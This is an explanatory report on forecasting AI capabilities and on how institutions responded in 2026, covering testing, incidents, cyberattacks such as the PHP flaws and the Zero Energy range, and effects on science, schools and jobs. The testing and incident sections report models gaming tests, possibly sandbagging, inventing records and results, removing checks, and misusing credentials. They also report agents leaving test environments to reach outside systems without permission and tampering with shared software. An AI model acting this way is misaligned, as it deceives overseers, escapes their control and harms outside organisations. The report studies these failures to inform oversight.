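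A small group's forecast can also swing when only a few people change their minds. METR's (2025) pilot survey about faster AI research had only eight experts and ten superforecasters. If two of eight people change their minds, support for a view can go from half to three quarters. A panel's forecast can also shift just because different people answered (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this by measuring the change in opinion since summer 2025 only among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both times. Both groups had come to expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040, and the superforecasters had moved about twice as far as the experts.

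Clark dated his predictions in the Oxford lecture, two of them for November 2026. One was that AI would be good enough at biology to be "highly relevant" both to science and to the spread of biological weapons. The part about weapons had arguably come true before he spoke. Bengio and colleagues had already reported that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The part about science is too vague to score. The other prediction was that AI would manage some parts of Clark's life without supervision, which only he can confirm.

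His next prediction is that by April 2027, people working with AI will have made a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize, but the committee could take decades to award it. He also expects autonomous companies with tens of millions of dollars in revenue by November 2027, which should be easier to check.

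## Whether surprising developments can be foreseen

A forecaster can correctly predict AI's average score and still miss the one ability that causes trouble. Suppose an index covers 100 tasks, and models learn to do two more of them every month, going from failing each task to doing it within a single month. The index rises by a steady two points a month, so its future values are easy to predict. But the trend doesn't show whether next month's tasks will be translating poems and booking flights or will include breaking into a power company's computers.

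Claude Mythos Preview made a jump of this kind in April 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes it as the first model that could automatically find large numbers of severe software flaws. It stood out much less on METR's time horizon measure, where its range overlapped heavily with that of Claude Opus 4.6.

### The debate about emergent abilities

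Researchers have argued since 2022 about how sudden such changes are. That year, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", a definition quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). Examples included reasoning in several steps and some specialised coding tasks. Small models did no better than guessing at these tasks, but performance rose steeply once models passed a certain size. Extrapolating from the small models' results wouldn't have predicted the rise, so developers couldn't know in advance what a larger model would be able to do.

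The word "emergent" has acquired a looser meaning. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), some researchers use it for any ability that developers didn't explicitly train a model to have, whether or not it appears suddenly. The difference matters for preparation because testers can foresee an unplanned ability if it grows slowly and they know to look for it.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that sudden jumps in AI abilities might be a mirage created by the way researchers score tests. Many tests count an answer as right or wrong and give no credit for getting closer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if researchers instead measure how much probability a model gives to the right answer, improvement is often smooth and predictable.

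*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how this works with a simple formula:

score = a × log(size) + b

Suppose a model's test score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in its size, and the pass mark is 60. Three models, each ten times larger than the one before, score 45, 55 and 65. The third model's pass would seem sudden to someone who saw only the results "fail, fail, pass", but someone who saw the first two scores could have predicted it.

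### A task with ten steps

All-or-nothing scoring matters most for long tasks, because a single mistake can ruin the result. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the others, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Success at each step | All 10 steps | All 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
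| 99% | 90% | 74% |

When a model's success rate at each step rises from 80% to 95%, it goes from usually failing a ten-step task to usually completing it. A 30-step task still looks out of reach, with a 21% chance of success, but raising the success rate at each step to 99% increases that chance to 74%.

The Remote Labor Index scores whole projects in this way. Its best result rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. If every project consisted of ten independent steps, the success rate at each step would have had to rise only from about 69% to 92% to produce that change. Real projects are less regular, and an agent can sometimes notice and correct its own mistakes, so the calculation only illustrates how a moderate improvement could produce such a large jump.

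Schaeffer's argument is encouraging for forecasters, because they can look for smooth progress beneath a sudden result. But the jump in completed tasks is still real for the people it affects, even if progress on each step was gradual. A client pays for a finished project, and a hospital suffers from a completed attack. To foresee the jump, somebody has to know which task matters, divide it into steps and measure models' progress on those steps before a model can do the whole task.

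### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

Some sudden changes remain when researchers use smoother scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on two large sets of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese. Besides counting correct answers, the researchers measured the probability models gave to the right answer and the average squared error of their probabilities. All three measures improved sharply once the models' pre-training loss, which measures how badly they predict text, fell below a certain level.

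An abrupt change can still be predictable. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer suddenly became better at using earlier parts of a text after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) of training. Anyone who had seen this jump in a few models could have predicted it in the next. But nobody knows the threshold for an ability that no model has yet shown.

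*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that smoother scores remove some jumps in ability but not others. Chance can also determine whether a model gains an ability, since models trained in the same way from different random starting points can split into a group that has it and a group that doesn't. The average over many such models changes gradually, while each model seems to jump. A forecaster could then estimate the chance that the next model will have the ability, but could not say whether it will.

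*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in very small models too, so researchers can study some of these changes with little compute. But most of this work concerns pre-training, so even a reliable rule about size or pre-training loss would not cover many of the changes between recent model generations.

Since nobody can list every AI ability in advance, societies also need ways to notice new ones while there is still time to limit the harm. Mythos Preview, for example, arrived well ahead of Epoch AI's cybersecurity trend, but Anthropic noticed its abilities in time to give selected defenders a head start.

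### Tests before release

Developers test models before release to find dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests, which the company usually writes after finding a particular failure and repeats on later models to see whether the problem is getting better or worse. To find new problems, OpenAI also uses AI auditor agents, which look for ways to make a model misbehave and change their approach after each attempt. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

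Another method is to take real conversations with an older model and let the new one continue them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in such a simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 coding tasks. Examples included inventing research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services.

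Rarer failures are much harder to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one of every 400 tasks on average, testers need to run about 1,200 tasks. For a one-in-a-million failure, they need about three million. A popular model can complete that many tasks soon after release, so its users may be the first to see the failure.

Unexpected behaviour can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model broke rules and exploited loopholes more often than any public model METR had evaluated. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable.

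Surprising developments are also harder to foresee when models can recognise tests. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

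Tests can exaggerate problems too. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how a test works respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. The tests were still useful for comparing models, because those that did better on them tended to do better in real use. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute said that many tests of whether models scheme against their developers rely on anecdotes and lack control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* gives the example of an Anthropic experiment in which a model used blackmail. Much of the news coverage didn't mention that the researchers had set out to make the model do this and had tried repeatedly. Such an experiment can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it will happen.

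### What a clean test result can rule out

Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a serious hidden fault, and a test catches half of them without ever raising a false alarm (these figures are invented). The other 95 models pass, and five of them, about 5%, have the fault. If faulty models can recognise the test and pass it nine times out of ten, 99 models pass and nine of them have the fault, so passing the test lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 9%.

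Developers therefore combine tests with other evidence. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have a severe unknown fault that affected their behaviour in most situations. It relied on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause such faults, an analysis of how it had trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It said that each of these alone showed only that such a fault was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support a stronger conclusion, provided that they don't all fail for the same reason. But if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, both the new test results and any good behaviour by earlier models in tests would be weaker evidence. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities or behaviour change suddenly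 as models get larger.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the limits on what the models could do, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

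Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing. The review is still strong evidence that current testing can't rule out hidden problems, because the reviewers found the company's case inadequate even though they agreed with its overall rating. Evaluators also have to repeat any judgement that depends on the limits of a model's abilities, because each new generation removes some of those limits.

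Assessing a model only once it is released may be too late. Anthropic's staff were already heavily using an unreleased model, called Model 2 in the August report, to write software and generate training data. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise that assessed the agents Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

### Studies of how much AI helps novices

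Uplift studies try to measure directly how much a model would help someone who wanted to make a weapon, which its score on biology questions doesn't show. Researchers randomly divide people with little expertise into two groups, give only one group the model, and compare how well they do on harmless tasks that require similar skills. In a hypothetical study where 20 of 100 people succeed with ordinary internet access and 35 of 100 succeed when they also have the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

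These studies have influenced what companies do. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei writes that concerning results in biological uplift trials are one reason for Anthropic's strict filters. He also says the company has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. But the filters often stop biologists from doing legitimate work.

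An uplift study measures people and AI working together, which is closer to actual misuse than an exam. But recruiting people and watching them work takes time, and a better model may appear before the results do. METR's first trial with programmers was out of date within about a year. Volunteers may also give up sooner than a determined criminal would, and a harmless task may be easier or harder than the dangerous one it replaces. Above all, researchers can study only dangers they have already thought of this way.

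### Incident reporting

Reports of how AI systems fail in use can reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that a user had told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent had turned off security alerts because it applied the instruction to monitoring notifications too. This misunderstanding would have been hard to predict, but now that OpenAI has published it, other developers can check whether their agents do the same.

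In several cases in 2026, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI left their test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how long it can take a company to notice. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its tests and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while collecting records for METR, it found that the search had missed some records, including one of an incident from January. By then it had replaced the model involved. It then searched about 481 million records, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found no other case as serious.

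The company found the January incident in August while preparing records for an outside evaluator, and might not have found it otherwise. This is a good argument for outside investigations, since a company that searches its own records can miss things without trying to hide them.

Incidents can also improve the other methods. According to SiliconANGLE, they led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Anthropic also wrote three new pre-release tests based on its own incidents and OpenAI's, as SC Media reports in *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent*. However, an incident or near miss has to happen before anyone can report it, so reporting is much more useful for frequent, minor failures than for a catastrophe that might happen only once.

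### Scenarios

Scenarios let people prepare for events that have never happened. Scenario writers choose a few uncertain variables that would make a large difference, combine them in different ways, and describe what each combination might lead to. Officials can then check whether a policy would work in all of these futures or only in the one they expect.

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), bases its scenarios on two main variables. One is whether AI systems that do AI research bring rapid progress or progress levels off. The other is whether one organisation dominates advanced AI or several compete. These give four combinations, but CFG also considered other factors and wrote five scenarios, each with two endings. In Plateau, progress slows and many developers offer small, cheap models. In Take-off, an American and a Chinese company race each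 other while AI agents take over their research.

A government can also use CFG's two variables as warning signs of which future is approaching, by watching how fast the leading companies' research is speeding up and how far behind their competitors are. At the end of 2026, both signs point more towards Take-off than Plateau. In Plateau, progress has levelled off by now, which hasn't happened. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, and open-weight models are only months behind. But these signs can be hard to see from outside. In Take-off, the American company keeps its best model for internal use, and its open model that amazes the public is already five months out of date.

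CFG came surprisingly close to one real series of events. In one ending of Plateau, a company makes a breakthrough in mid-2027, an open-weight model matches it four months later, and people remove the model's safeguards and use it for automated hacking. In reality, GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview after about five months, and researchers soon found simple ways around its safeguards. CFG had placed these events more than a year too late, and in a world where AI progress had mostly stalled. Planners would have benefited from using the story to ask what would happen if an open-weight model caught up, but they would have been late if they had relied on its dates.

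This match is weak evidence that CFG can predict the future, because some resemblance is likely when there are ten endings. Detail also tends to make a story feel more believable, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true in full. If a scenario contains ten independent events that are each 80% likely, the chance that all of them happen is 11%, the same as for the ten-step task.

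### Crisis games

In a crisis game, people act out decisions in a scenario instead of only reading about it. This can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to act, or that nobody has the authority to give an order. Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven two-hour games about unrest linked to advanced AI, and reported on them in *Infinite Potential*. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, took the roles of the president's most senior national security advisers.

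In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and about losing their jobs to AI. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to respond in time because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart, which made it hard to work out who was responsible. They concluded that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough. They also thought the campaign worked because many people already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because its messages were convincing.

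Another problem was that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND recommends deciding in advance who would lead the response, sharing information faster and treating public trust as a matter of national security. A government can check some of these findings without running another game, for instance by asking a governor's office whom it would call during an attack.

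A game can't show how likely such an attack is, because its designers decided beforehand that China would attack. Seven sessions also can't measure the chance that the real response would fail, because they all used the same basic scenario and the players weren't the officials who would make the decisions. If six of the seven groups had failed to identify the attacker in time, that wouldn't mean the United States had an 86% chance of failing, since a harder scenario or different players could have produced a very different number.

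### When people miss an event they foresaw

People can foresee an event precisely and still disagree about whether it has happened. Anthropic decided in advance that automated AI research might start to become dangerous once progress was twice as fast as before AI began to speed it up. This threshold is meant as an early warning, much like the triggers MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend. In August 2026 the company said it hadn't yet reached the threshold, though it admitted it was less confident about this.

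METR, which had access to extensive non-public data, was less sure that Anthropic was still below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Almost four months after 15 July, outsiders still couldn't say whether a warning sign that Anthropic had defined in advance had appeared.

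Part of the difficulty comes from the definition. To know whether the pace of progress has doubled, evaluators have to estimate how fast it would have been without AI, which nobody can observe directly. They also need access to a company's data and enough people to study it. Few people outside the companies can do this work, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers.

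## How fast society has adapted so far

Warning signs help only if institutions act on them in time. Cybersecurity in 2026 is the best test so far of whether they do, because the new AI abilities, the attacks and the fixes all have fairly exact dates. Scientific publishing, schools and the job market have had longer to respond to AI, but their problems are harder to measure.

### From the small test network to the hardest one

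Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures how far AI agents get when told to break in. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small test network, a task of 32 steps. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

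Other models soon caught up. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to take over the network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also beat a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten.

AISI meanwhile spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The designers had planted a way into earlier networks, but not into this one. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the target in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took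 about 15 hours and cost $168, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts the cost of the model's fastest attempt at about $50.

Several conditions made this easier than a real attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated software protected the computers, but no security team was watching. Some Windows protections were switched off because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and used none of the cloud services most companies rely on.

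AISI still considers the result a lower bound, because a bigger budget, better tools or human guidance could all improve it. This is a reasonable judgement of what the models can do, but it doesn't measure how likely a company is to suffer a break-in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a separate test of attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the most difficult challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

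Real attacks and attempts to prepare for them took place in the same months:

| 2026 | AI abilities and attacks | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Only selected defenders get it |
| 15 April | | British ministers write to businesses |
| August | OpenAI can't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra | OpenAI delays Astra and gives defenders a less restricted model |
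| September | AI-assisted attacks begin to rise markedly | OpenAI presents Astra with extra safeguards |
| 1–16 October | Japanese companies report 830 breaches | Japan's government issues a warning on the 9th |
| 20 October | Details of flaws in PHP leak | PHP publishes fixes the next day |
| 26 November | Attack on Britain's benefits department | The department takes services offline |
| 1 December | AISI reports the Zero Energy result | The NCSC tells organisations to redo old risk assessments |

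### What people had foreseen

Experts described the coming threat rather well. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the NCSC noted that the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks had already shrunk to days, and expected AI to shorten it further. It thought most attacks would be faster versions of familiar ones. It also expected a "digital divide" between organisations that kept up and a large number that didn't.

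The NCSC did worse on timing. It called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, which means a chance of about 25% to 35% on the British government's scale. The agency now considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Zero Energy was only a simulation, so it doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy test, but two solved it the first time AISI used it. In November 2025, AISI also estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. Over the 13 months to December 2026, the first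 estimate implies roughly a threefold increase and the second a sevenfold one. An organisation could therefore have chosen the right defences in 2025 and still thought it had much more time to install them than it did.

### Who got the head start

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, was the first large attempt to use the time before a dangerous ability spread. OpenAI took a similar step in August, when it expanded Daybreak, its programme for defenders, and offered vetted members a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refused fewer security requests (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). Ordinary versions had often refused defenders' requests because the companies were trying to stop attackers.

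Giving only selected organizations access to Mythos Preview left gaps, even inside the American government. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, the National Security Agency had access when CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks and critical infrastructure, did not. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They want security experts to use AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies.

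Most organisations received advice rather than access to the model. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* reports that, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, British ministers wrote to company boards asking them to take responsibility for cybersecurity, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for free warnings from the NCSC. That is very fast for a government, but the letter protects a company only after someone there has carried out these steps.

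### The PHP emergency

Around 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language whose development relies on a small nonprofit, the PHP Foundation. In August, researchers who used AI told PHP's developers about two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a website's server without a password. The flaws had been there for about a decade.

Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026) dates the first report of the flaws to 1 August, 81 days before the developers published the fixes on 21 October. They had meant to keep the details secret until then, but the details leaked on 20 October and they had to rush. The details may have leaked even earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that someone tried to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy computers on 17 October. Cloudflare, a web security company, saw thousands of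 attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it.

The NCSC advised organisations that couldn't install the fixes to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia did so, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its own advice. Three weeks later there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Some experts concluded that the threat had been overblown, because attacking a live website was harder than demonstrating the flaw. But the shutdowns and quick repairs also removed many targets, and nobody can tell from the number of break-ins how much this mattered compared with the difficulty of the attack.

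Website owners were very unevenly protected. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* reports that almost 73% of PHP installations used versions that were no longer officially supported. *php2shell*, from the hosting company OVHcloud, describes how the company's engineers wrote their own fixes for old versions that had no official one. OVHcloud runs more than 6 million websites on 5,000 servers. A bakery with a website on those servers was protected without doing anything, while a larger business that ran an old version on its own server had to find a fix itself, or might not have known it needed one.

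The developers had known about the underlying weakness since 2024, but work on it kept stalling. The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation 'under-funded' with only 1 full-time staff member, director says* gives a likely reason. The foundation had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, and PHP was receiving nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier without twice as many reviewers. The foundation did respond to the threat from AI, but the money and attention came too late for this flaw. In June, The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) described a new effort to find flaws in other PHP projects, whose maintainers were almost all glad of the help.

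Hurried repairs can also cause damage. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), found no evidence that a cyberattack had caused them or that they were connected. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. The NCSC now tells organisations to install security fixes within hours rather than days, which leaves them less time to check that a fix won't break something else.

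### The attacks of the autumn

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers had connected AI models to ordinary hacking tools, so the models could plan an attack, look at the result and try again. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the agency's view that the weaknesses they exploited weren't new and that ordinary hackers could already do everything the tools allowed. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) adds that attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

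This rise began around the time of the release of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview's abilities. The NCSC's description doesn't support the conclusion that the adaptation buffer ran out on schedule, because attackers who only exploit well-known weaknesses don't need a model that good.

Official statistics can miss such a change for months. The NCSC's annual report came out on 3 November but covered the year to 31 August, so its figures exclude everything from September onwards. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives the main figures as 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 80 were nationally significant.

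Japan has more recent data because companies there must report leaks of personal information within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* cites official figures of fewer than 200 breaches a month from April to June, a steady rise from July, and 830 in the first 16 days of October, or 52 a day, about 15 times the daily average for the previous fiscal year.

The number of separate attacks probably rose by much less than the number of reports, because one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many customers to file reports. The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* describes a single ransomware attack on a cloud provider that cut off services for 495 companies and local governments. A newspaper and a security firm counted just over 500 attacks on Japanese companies in 2026 by early October, compared with 473 in all of 2025,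 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan warns for increased vigilance against rising cyberattacks* (2026). Their count ended before most of the October reports, so it doesn't establish how large the jump was. Investigators only suspect that AI played a part in many of the breaches.

In late November, a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. The prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have made the attack possible, though the government hasn't named them. The department noticed the attack on a Thursday night and took services offline as a precaution. Pylas (2026), in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*, reports that the department kept paying pensions and benefits as normal and had found no evidence of stolen personal data. This was a modest success for resilience because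 the most important service survived, but people couldn't use some of the department's online services for days. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *DWP cyber attack* praised the quick shutdown and called such measures a "symptom of limited containment". A department that could isolate one part of its network wouldn't have had to switch off so much.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

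AI seems to have helped defenders most with finding flaws. They have early access to the best models and know their own systems. At $168 an attempt, a company could test its network as thoroughly as AISI tested Zero Energy for less than many firms pay for an hour or two of consulting. Repairing the flaws still takes skilled people, who are scarce. Attackers have the advantage from the time a fix is published until it is installed.

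As a made-up example, suppose attackers need six hours to turn a published fix into a working attack. A company that installs fixes in 12 hours is exposed for six hours, and one that takes three days is exposed for 66. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one hour, the careful company's exposure nearly doubles to 11 hours, while the slow one's rises only to 71. Faster attacks therefore mainly reduce the advantage of organisations that were already careful. Slow organisations are more threatened by cheaper attacks, because criminals who once had to choose their targets can now try everyone.

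The NCSC expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities during 2027. With the lag of four to six months that the agency uses, such models would be available to anyone between January and March. An organisation that started preparing when AISI published its result on 1 December would have one to three months. The lag might be longer. AISI warned that its comparison of open and closed models, which reflected frontier progress up to February 2026, couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the later jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

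No person or AI was responding to the attack on Zero Energy in Britain's tests, so they can't show how the balance between attackers and defenders will shift once defenders use equally good AI to watch their networks. Futurescot reports that the NCSC is building a national AI system, called Cyber Shield, to find and respond to attacks across the country.

### Why other dangers may go differently

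Societies can learn to respond to new threats more easily in cybersecurity than in public health. Engineers at one hosting company can protect 6 million websites by copying a fix to every server, and they can see within minutes how many attackers are trying to get in. A vaccine can't be copied this way, and a new disease may spread for weeks before doctors recognise it. Software also fails often enough for people to practise, but a country that had responded well to thousands of small break-ins would still have no experience of an engineered pandemic.

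Biology is safer than hacking in one respect, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can therefore intervene at steps that have no equivalent in hacking. Controls on the models themselves look less dependable. In October AISI found that leaving dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. We can therefore learn little from the events of 2026 about how quickly society could respond to a biological attack, or how often one might succeed.

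Loss of control differs even more from an ordinary cyberattack, because the attacker may be a system that the defenders are running. This happened to AISI in 2026, when agents in a routine cybersecurity test took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI later investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had tried to tamper with software that other people rely on. Backups and the ability to isolate part of a network would help against an agent like this, but much less against a more capable system that already managed the backups.

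### Scientific papers

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has received a flood of AI-assisted work. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and its moderators saw more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Its staff called the limit a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026).

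Submissions still rose 4% in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). That is slightly more than the 3% a month that a doubling in two years implies. One month isn't enough to judge the cap, and the total might have risen further without it. But a limit on each person does little if most of the growth comes from more people submitting. If 1,000 researchers submit one paper each and 20 submit ten, a cap of two papers each cuts the total from 1,200 to 1,040, but a 16% increase in the larger group brings it back to 1,200.

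The limit can still make the system fairer by stopping a few people from taking up much of the moderators' time. But if submissions keep growing, arXiv will also need an easier way to tell good papers from papers with little substance.

### Schools

The two largest school districts in the United States restricted AI in September 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT was released. New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, September 2026).

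The districts had very little good evidence to go on. Two months later, a Stanford review found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test whether AI caused students to learn more or less. According to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026), students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

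A ban stops both kinds of use. That may be sensible for young children while teachers work out how to tell the two apart, and a district can lift a ban much more easily than it can teach skills that students missed. But a ban at school doesn't control what students do at home, and the district learns nothing from it unless somebody measures the results. If Los Angeles let some randomly chosen schools use AI only for practice, it could learn more about cause and effect than it could from most of the papers in the review.

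### Young workers

Researchers don't yet agree on whether AI is reducing young people's employment, so governments don't know how large a problem they need to address. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that in the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount hasn't noticeably fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reports that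 youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Suppose a French firm has 100 employees, and each year ten usually leave and the firm hires ten young people to replace them. If only six leave one year and the firm hires six, hiring falls by 40% while the headcount stays at 100. The experienced staff notice no change, but four young people the firm would usually have hired have to look for work elsewhere.

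The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for the whole decline. If hiring falls in jobs that AI can't do, something else, such as a weak economy, must be causing at least part of the decline. The American gap is harder to explain this way because it is between young people in exposed jobs and their peers, though exposed industries may have had other troubles. Together, the studies suggest that AI has affected some young people starting their careers, but they show no sign yet of mass unemployment.

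### How long each response took

| Problem | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of the PHP flaws | Emergency fixes | 1 day |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview | British ministers' letter | 8 days |
| First report of a PHP flaw | Fixes | 81 days |
| Rising breaches in Japan | National warning | about 3 months |
| Growth in arXiv submissions | Limit of two papers a month | about 2 years |
| Students' use of ChatGPT | The two districts' restrictions | almost 4 years |
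| Fewer openings for young workers | No agreed explanation yet | about 4 years so far |

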